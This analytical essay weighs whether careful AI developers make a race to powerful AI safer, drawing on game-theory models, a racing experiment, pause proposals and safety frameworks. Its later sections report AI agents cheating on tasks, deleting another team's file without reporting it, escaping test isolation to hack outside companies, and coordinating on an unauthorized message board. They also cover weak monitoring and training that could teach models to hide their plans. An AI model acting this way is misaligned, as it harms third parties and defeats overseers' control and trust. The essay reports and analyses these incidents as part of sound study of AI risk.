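Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant. This is correct in the strict sense, because if B holds back, A now gets 3 whether it races or not. But racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if B races. A should therefore still race if it thinks there is even a small chance that B will race and that it can't change that chance.

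Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country's choice affects its rival's. They argue that a country that races convinces its rival that it has to race too. Suppose B is certain to race if A does. With the revised payoffs, A then gets 1 by racing, and does better by holding back if the chance of B racing anyway is below two-thirds. Even with the original payoffs, A should hold back if that chance is below one-third. The exact thresholds mean little, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to be taken seriously. But the calculation shows that a prisoner's dilemma leads to a race only if neither side can influence the other.

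Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They mention in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, and if a second racer adds enough to the danger, both countries racing would be worse than losing, and racing would be a mistake even against a rival who races. Builders who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more have to take seriously the possibility that racing is a mistake.

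### Trusting only yourself

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large danger would not frighten everyone into slowing down, because a catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it.

In Tan's model, two developers are close to deploying AGI. Let π be the chance that the AGI is aligned, V its value to whoever controls it, I the cost of deploying it, and D what each side loses in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

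- for the developer who deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other developer, −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a developer goes first or second, so it cancels out of the comparison. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose, with invented figures, that π is 90%, I is 1 and D is 100. Each developer prefers to go first if AGI is worth more than about 1.1, but deploying it has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than about 12.2. Tan calls the range between those two figures the suicide region, where both sides rush to deploy AGI even though each expects to lose by it. If the catastrophe is worse and D rises to 1,000, the upper figure rises to about 112 but the lower one doesn't change, so the region grows and neither developer is deterred.

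Tan then supposes that each developer trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. The danger no longer cancels out, and it now gives the developer a reason to deploy first. The advantage of going first grows by D multiplied by the difference between the developer's estimates of its own and its rival's chances of alignment. If it puts its own chance at 90% and its rival's at 88%, that adds 2, which is more than the cost of deployment, so it would rather deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. A developer therefore moves faster the more it fears a catastrophe. Tan calls this the savior's trap and gives Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of people who reason this way. Two rivals can both believe they are the safer one, but at least one of them must be wrong.

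Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that if one developer waits, its rival deploys straight away. If the rival waited too, or if waiting gave both of them time to raise π, waiting would make a catastrophe less likely, and the danger would no longer cancel out. Tan assumes that AGI is coming anyway, so the model can't be evidence that it is. Tan accepts that the outcome may be different before a race has started, and cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can stably cooperate if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

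The model suggests that guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize would weaken the incentive to go first, and that an equal split would remove it. Tan also proposes making developers liable for the damage they cause, but nobody could collect compensation if AI caused human extinction.

A race can start even when nobody wants to win. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who all care only about the common good. Any one of them can take a step that affects everyone, and each estimates whether it would do more good than harm. Their errors are random, so some estimates are too optimistic and others too pessimistic. If each person acts on her own judgment, whether the step is taken depends on the most optimistic estimate, because it only takes one person who thinks the step worthwhile.

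Suppose the step is harmful, with a value of −1, and people's estimates of its value are typically off by about the same amount (a standard deviation of 1). Even if nobody is selfish or biased, one person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person ask what she should believe if her estimate were the most optimistic in the group. In one version of their model, four people who reason this way should each act only if they estimate the step's value to be at least about one standard deviation above zero. They also point out that the curse works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's agreement, as some treaties do, because the most pessimistic member can block it.

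The unilateralist's curse fits the start of an AI race better than a decision to join one. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it, and careful developers deny this. But people who found AI companies in order to be the careful ones will tend to be those with the highest opinion of their own care, so they too have reason to discount their own judgment. Someone thinking of founding another such company might ask why so many people who share her fears decided against it.

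### What people do in a race

These models describe how rational players would behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play an online race for money. Each person played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew when it would stop. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split the prize.

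A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. At the 90% level, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each over a race of average length, compared with about 7 each if they always chose Unsafe, yet people still often chose Unsafe.

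Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and those who disliked risk in a separate test didn't choose Unsafe less often.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. Among players who had just played Safe and were level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high after an opponent chose Unsafe as after an opponent chose Safe. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this, the finding that gives the study its title, is weaker. The pattern was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). On average, winners chose Unsafe more often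 than losers, as expected in a game where Unsafe moves are faster.

The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need retesting on new data. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. Still, the copying fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that one side's racing makes the other race. It also suggests that caution can spread, since players were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had played Safe.

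### Can developers slow down together?

In June 2026, Anthropic asked for a worldwide agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The following month, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed within a day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

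The letter says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories therefore see themselves in a situation like the one in the first payoff table, and want someone to change the payoffs. But Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Signing required little sacrifice, so it is only modest evidence of what their companies would do if slowing down required a lot.

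Altman's behavior that summer is slightly better evidence. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Tan predicts that accidents short of a catastrophe won't deter anyone from racing. A single pause hardly refutes that, but OpenAI did pause without an agreement.

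When Amodei called for pacing in September, both Altman and Musk responded favorably, as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes. Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that others can check whether they keep their promises. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
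3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei says some forms of the second step are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products, so companies that all wanted to slow down might still need permission to do it together.

Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doesn't think Amodei should set the pace, and he observes that Anthropic is currently winning. A slowdown for everyone would suit the company in front. That doesn't make it a bad idea, and the leading players in the experiment also tended to be more careful. But the companies behind will want a guarantee that a slowdown won't lock in the current ranking permanently.

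In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between the United States and China, The Standard reported. In September the two governments added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant a warning. In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither country committed to slowing development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that rivals who want to limit a race need ways to verify compliance and punish violations. The two governments have agreed on neither, but an incident channel and shared testing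 methods would help anyone who later tried to limit the race.

Trump is one obstacle to going further. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and that a 14-day version already applies inside Anthropic. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says his proposals have been poorly received outside the company. Parekh notes that the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but also that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, has opposed Amodei on China and open models all year. Ordinary investors also have a lot of money at stake, as Axios estimates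 that about 40% of the value of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

The number of developers is another difficulty. If, hypothetically, six companies each independently had a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all six would keep it would be only 53%. A company that is far behind can break an agreement without doing much harm at first, but it gradually catches up. Chinese developers are the usual example, since they publish many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. By late 2026 the best of these models were only some months behind the leading American ones. If American companies paused for a long time and Chinese companies didn't, the American companies would lose their lead.

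If American companies held back, however, Chinese developers might slow down too. It is easier to catch up with a leading model than to build a better one, partly because a developer can train its own model on the leader's answers, a technique known as distillation. Willison reports that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on distillation "on an industrial scale", which suggests that the company thinks its rivals gain a lot from it. With less to copy, Chinese developers would probably take longer to build powerful AI than the present gap of a few months suggests, though nobody knows how much longer.

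### Does believing it make it true?

Karpf writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because laws and markets reward some uses of a technology and punish others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A small change to their second table illustrates this. Suppose racing alone has a payoff of 2.5, slightly less than the 3 each side gets when both hold back, because even a lone racer might lose control of its AI. Each side should then hold back if it thinks the chance of the other racing is below one-third, and race if it thinks the chance is higher. So if both sides confidently expect the same outcome, whether racing or restraint, they will bring it about.

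What each country believes about the other therefore matters, and American politicians may be wrong about China. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Trump has since said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could provoke a race by acting on the belief that one has already begun.

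Companies also build AI because it makes money, and they would continue even if every worried researcher stopped believing it was inevitable. Many investors and executives were never worried. Without the people who were, there would probably still be a race, but it would have fewer companies and might be slower.

Bostrom and colleagues tell the story of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realized in 1939 that splitting uranium might cause an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were finding the same thing. At first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British atomic bomb project. He later joined the Manhattan Project but left after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat, and the Americans finished the bomb without him.

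## Does a careful developer make AI safer overall?

Even if others will build powerful AI regardless, a careful company helps only if its presence makes the world safer. Its models may replace more dangerous ones, or its example may change what its rivals do. The second effect matters more for an existential catastrophe, because a single careless developer might be enough to cause one, however careful the rest are.

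### The race to the top

Amodei relies mostly on the second way, and his second essay on pacing describes how it should work. A careful company invents safety methods and publishes them, and other companies adopt them. Its good practices attract the best recruits, so its rivals copy the practices to compete for staff. It also publishes detailed analyses of the risks, which help the public oversee the whole industry, and it argues for suitable laws.

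He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

Amodei is well placed to see this happen, though he also has an interest in believing it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that it exaggerates how much recruits care about the practice. Candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic will praise it, and a rival may take that praise at face value. Another drawback is that every safety-minded researcher who chooses Anthropic is one fewer at a company that may need such people more.

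Market pressure should improve everyday reliability more than it improves protection against catastrophe, because customers can reward only what they notice. A business will notice if an AI agent deletes its files, and may switch to another developer. But it can't easily tell whether a developer could keep a much more capable model under control.

Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works from behind, only less powerfully. The size of that difference is crucial, because if a company in second or third place could influence its rivals almost as much, it would be difficult to justify speeding up the field by leading.

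Suppose the risk of extinction without the careful company is 12% (the figures here are invented). The company's example improves everyone's practices enough to cut that risk by a fifth, to 9.6%. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, and this raises the risk by a quarter, the risk is back at 12%. In general, if better practices cut the risk by a fraction *a* and haste raises it by a fraction *b*, the company makes the world safer only if (1 − *a*)(1 + *b*) is less than 1. Amodei believes that *a* is large enough to meet this condition, and Mowshowitz doesn't.

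### How safety frameworks spread

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks, documents in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish their own, and Meta did so in early 2025.

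That order of events fits Amodei's account, but Anthropic wasn't the only influence. An outside evaluation group now called METR had helped develop the idea of a scaling policy. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and companies made the Seoul promises to governments too. OpenAI's framework came out only three months after Anthropic's, so its staff had probably already begun work on something similar. Anthropic may have sped up the spread of frameworks and shaped their content, but some version of them would probably have appeared without it.

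Developers' shared practice has since expanded from documents to assessments. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents working inside the companies might escape human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the assessment. Three of the four were competing with the company that had adopted a framework first, and no law required them to join.

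Anthropic's influence on law is more mixed. Amodei says the company played a key role in SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. He also says, in a reply to critics reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that Anthropic argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. A law does more for the race to the top than one company's example, because it binds companies that feel no pressure to follow that example.

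But in October 2026 someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. It would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, and Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than passing no bill. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned the company's published proposals into legislative language and left out some things it wanted. By late November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Public criticism seems to have pushed the careful developer toward supporting stronger regulation.

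### The promise to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made an unusually demanding promise to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, in the third version of the policy, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. It kept the policy, under which it publishes regular risk reports on its models.

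In its new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe". The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, according to the policy as quoted by Futurism. This applies the participation argument to a promise that was supposed to limit it. In 2023 Anthropic said in effect that it would take part only while it could do so safely. Since February it has held that taking part may be safer than stopping, even when it cannot give an assurance of safety.

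The reasoning might be correct, but every other developer can use it too. In its newsletter *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety describes a vicious cycle in which looser promises speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their promises further. OpenAI had already moved in this direction in April 2025, when it revised its framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies copied one another in writing frameworks, and each has also cited its rivals' behavior as a reason to weaken them.

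Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He also points to costly choices Anthropic has made, including strong filters against help with biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Anthropic made some of the sacrifices after the promise was no longer in force. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) credits Anthropic with delaying its next large training run, moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and embedding outside evaluators in the company. Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team there until the summer of 2026 and left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence.

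Within about nine months, Anthropic gave up a promise to slow down and then partly slowed down. Although the slowdown matters more for the risk from its next model, the promise may have mattered more for its rivals. They can plan around a commitment that holds under pressure, but they can infer little from a voluntary delay about what Anthropic will do next time.

Zarkesh sees the February change as part of a longer drift. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see a push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable. At each stage, a company that believes it is the most responsible developer has an altruistic reason not to fall behind, and Zarkesh grew disturbed by how strong a case anyone needed to make for a decision that might cause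 Anthropic to lose its position. Fortune (2026) reports a similar complaint from Coxon, who wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, thinks Anthropic's policies were never as protective as their reputation suggested, because from the start they concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that current chatbots cause. If she is right, the company lost less in February than its supporters fear, but its policies were also a weaker example for its rivals.

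### Whose models behave better?

If careful companies make a difference, it should show in how their models behave. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. It keeps the test items private so developers cannot train on them.

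Cheating here means taking a shortcut that meets the scoring criteria without doing the job properly, or taking an unacceptable action to get the job done. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

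| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These differences are too large to be noise. They support Amodei's claim that the danger depends on how people build AI, because models with broadly similar abilities can behave very differently. According to Faisal, the seven lowest scores all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, both founded by people who feared what careless developers would do.

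But xAI began that way too, and its model cheated in about half its runs. Anthropic, the company best known for caution, did not have the lowest rate either. Its Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider gap than the one between the best models of any two companies in the table. So a developer's founding purpose is a poor predictor of how often its models cheat. Low cheating rates also have a commercial explanation, because customers dislike agents that delete their files.

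The results also depend on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking challenges and checked each record individually. When models weren't warned against cheating, 37.1% of the successful runs involved it, and all but one model cheated. The strictest instructions reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. A model that behaves well on office tasks may behave much worse on hacking tasks.

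Wide gaps between companies suggest that some developers' models are safer than others', which supports the first way a careful company could help. But they are another problem for the race to the top, because the gaps would shrink if the careful company's example raised every rival to the same standard. xAI's score of 50.9% means that any influence Anthropic and OpenAI have on it has not worked yet, at least on cheating. Small gaps wouldn't prove the theory either, since they could mean that the careful company was no more careful than anyone else.

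### Is the careful company's record good because of its care?

A company could also point to its record. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low, up from "very low" in its previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its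 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. Still, the finding weakens any appeal to the company's record. If nothing terrible has happened mainly because the models are too weak, a careless company with equally weak models would also have avoided disaster. The real test of careful practice will come when models can do great harm, and by then a mistake may be impossible to correct.

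That time may be close in at least one respect. METR also examined the danger that AI will take over the work of developing AI and push progress beyond anyone's control. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic's February report, concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

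For the November review, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data, which few companies have done for a critic, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the company's stated reason, which is that the information could speed up other developers. That worry is sensible, but it limits one part of the race to the top. Amodei wants detailed risk analyses to help the public oversee the industry better, while competition gives a leading company good reasons to remove the most useful details.

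Anthropic does disclose embarrassing lapses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists lapses from the company's August report, including a training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behavior and a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. The company also admitted that it had let its grading affect models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is planning. Outsiders would not have known about most of this otherwise. The disclosures are a good example for rivals, and also evidence that a company can care a great deal about safety and still make basic mistakes.

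### Break-ins

OpenAI's founders wanted it to be the careful alternative to Google. But in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking abilities, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

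The incident shows that a company founded with good intentions can still contain its agents poorly a decade later. To conclude from it that the world would be safer without OpenAI, we would also need to know whether the company that took its place would have isolated its agents better, or would have admitted an escape.

Anthropic's record is also imperfect. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. It later found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. The first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth case. Anthropic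 then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on a separate incident. It had deliberately allowed internet access while testing Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had first told Congress in a letter that the earlier break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not a sign of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that letter, and Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled it better.

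These incidents are not a fair basis for ranking the two companies, because the tests gave their models different opportunities to misbehave and only an investigation could uncover what happened. The order of events is more informative. OpenAI disclosed its break-in first, and Anthropic then searched its own records and published what it found. The dates suggest but do not prove that the first disclosure prompted the second. If it did, this is a small example of OpenAI influencing Anthropic towards better practice.

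### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They write that the company has used its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public, weakened its safety pledges, and lobbied for regulation that serves its interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

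The Center for AI Safety organized the statement and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center cites the February change to the scaling policy and says Anthropic has presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton, and several leaders of campaigns to pause AI.

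They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. People who want AI to stop and people who want it to speed up cannot agree on what the world would be like without Anthropic, but the statement commits them only to the view that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved.

For that reason the statement doesn't contradict premise (2), which requires a company only to reduce the risk, not to be safe. But it does weaken the mechanism, because if recruits, customers and lawmakers reward a company for a reputation that its conduct no longer justifies, its rivals learn to cultivate the same reputation rather than act carefully.

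*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), which appeared eleven days later, concludes from Anthropic's actions that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead over other developers to do alignment research. It would then go on to superintelligence and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that would end the danger from other developers. Amodei denies part of this, writing that the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

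CA23 thinks the plan is deeply flawed but first lists six points in its defense:

1. Lasting safety from existential catastrophe is very hard to achieve, and this is one of very few fully worked-out plans for it.
2. If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the strategy might be the best one.
3. People today are not very moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to gain power.
4. Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways.
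5. Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
6. Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, compared with what they would have been.

Only the last three defenses are about whether a careful developer makes AI safer than it would otherwise be. The fourth has looked less obvious since Gray Swan published its results, at least for cheating. The fifth is true, but whether the influence helps depends on what Anthropic asks for, and its leaked bill disappointed many of the people who had expected the most from the company. The sixth is the race to the top, and CA23, a severe critic, grants that it has probably worked to some extent. The second defense is odd for a company founded on the fear of misalignment, since it makes the company's strategy best only if that fear is mistaken.

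*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) makes a better case for having careful companies in the lead. If the world fails to agree on a global pause, the only time left for safety work may be the careful companies' lead over the nearest careless one. With a six-month lead, careful companies could stop just short of superintelligence, use their most advanced models to help study alignment, and release something safer before their rivals caught up. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one without a pause.

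This gives a careful developer a way to help even if no rival ever copies it. Whether it works depends on the size of the developer's lead, and CA23 expects Anthropic's to be less than a month. Several careful companies could pool their leads by pausing together, but they would have to trust one another. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic finds this hard because it justifies its own speed by its low opinion of its competitors. Trusting them more would weaken its reason for staying ahead.

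### The world without Anthropic

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had never existed. OpenAI might have kept the safety researchers who left and become more careful, or it might have faced less pressure to publish its policies and become less careful. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers better models to copy, and pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. He may be right, but neither he nor Amodei can compare this race with one that Anthropic never joined.

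Researchers could find partial, indirect evidence of a careful developer's influence by studying Anthropic, which has gone first on some safety practices and not on others. They could check whether rivals adopt the practices it champions sooner than equally useful ones it ignores. Its decision to give outside evaluators permanent access is a good test. The White House has since encouraged similar steps across the industry, which makes it harder to credit Anthropic alone if rivals follow. But if they grant full access early, before any law requires it, their decisions will be easier to attribute to Anthropic's example.

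Anthropic loosened its policies in February 2026, which allows a test of whether rivals also follow it in that direction. If they follow when Anthropic tightens its policies, they should also be more likely to loosen theirs after it does. A company that claims credit when rivals adopt stricter policies because of its example has to accept some blame if they loosen them for the same reason.

Measuring acceleration would require data that companies usually keep private. Zarkesh reports that OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and roughly indicate its progress before later training. If every developer published these figures with dates, outsiders could see whether a company's progress speeds up after a rival releases a stronger model. Records of internal deadlines would be even more useful, because a company that launches a model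 early in response to a competitor will often have written down why.

It would also help to ask Anthropic's staff what they would have done if the company didn't exist. If most of its best engineers would have joined OpenAI or Google, Anthropic may have moved capabilities work from one company to another without adding much to the total. If many would have stayed out of the field or worked on safety elsewhere, its existence has done more harm than its defenders assume. Their answers would be unreliable, since people are poor judges of what they would have done, but there are records of the job offers they turned down.

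Anthropic began the comparison in its August report, which has a section on the benefits of its operating as a frontier company. An outside group with access to the evidence could review that section as critically as METR reviewed the sections on risk, and estimate how much good and how much haste the company has caused.

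## What would be lost in medicine and education by waiting?

According to premise (3), powerful AI would bring large benefits, and much would be lost by delaying it. Developers who rely on this premise usually mention medicine first and education soon after. Someone can agree that the benefits in both fields would be enormous and still doubt that much would be lost by waiting a year or two. The size of the loss depends on which benefits need more powerful AI than we have now, and on how soon they would reach anyone.

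### The promises

Amodei made the most precise medical forecast in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after it arrives, which he thought could be as early as 2026. SmallBizTechnology (2024) lists some of the results he expected, including treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, an end to most cancers, cures for genetic disorders and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He called these predictions guesses and said they would almost certainly prove wrong in the details.

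In September 2026, he forecast that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, or by 2031 to 2036. The most optimistic schedule in the 2024 essay gave the same dates, so he has not moved them in two years. The newer forecast makes sense only if powerful AI is about to arrive. It is also a forecast of when cures will exist, and most patients will get them later than that.

The potential benefits for education are less precisely defined. One-to-one tutoring helps children learn, but few families can afford it, and AI could give every child a patient tutor at little cost. Machine Herald (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have each launched classroom products this year.

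### The cost of caution

The case against delay starts from the roughly 150,000 people who die each day, or 55 million a year. Sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI that could do their work might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions. Someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 would then have to take seriously the chance of one within a few years of such AI. On this view, each year of caution means millions of deaths that could have been prevented.

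Suppose AI would eventually prevent *B* deaths a year, building up to that level gradually. If the whole schedule slips by *d* years, the delay leads to *d* × *B* additional deaths in total, however slow the build-up. If *B* is 20 million, an invented figure, a one-year delay means 20 million more deaths and a six-month delay means 10 million. The true number is lower if ordinary medical research makes progress in the meantime, or if something other than AI would have held up the cures anyway.

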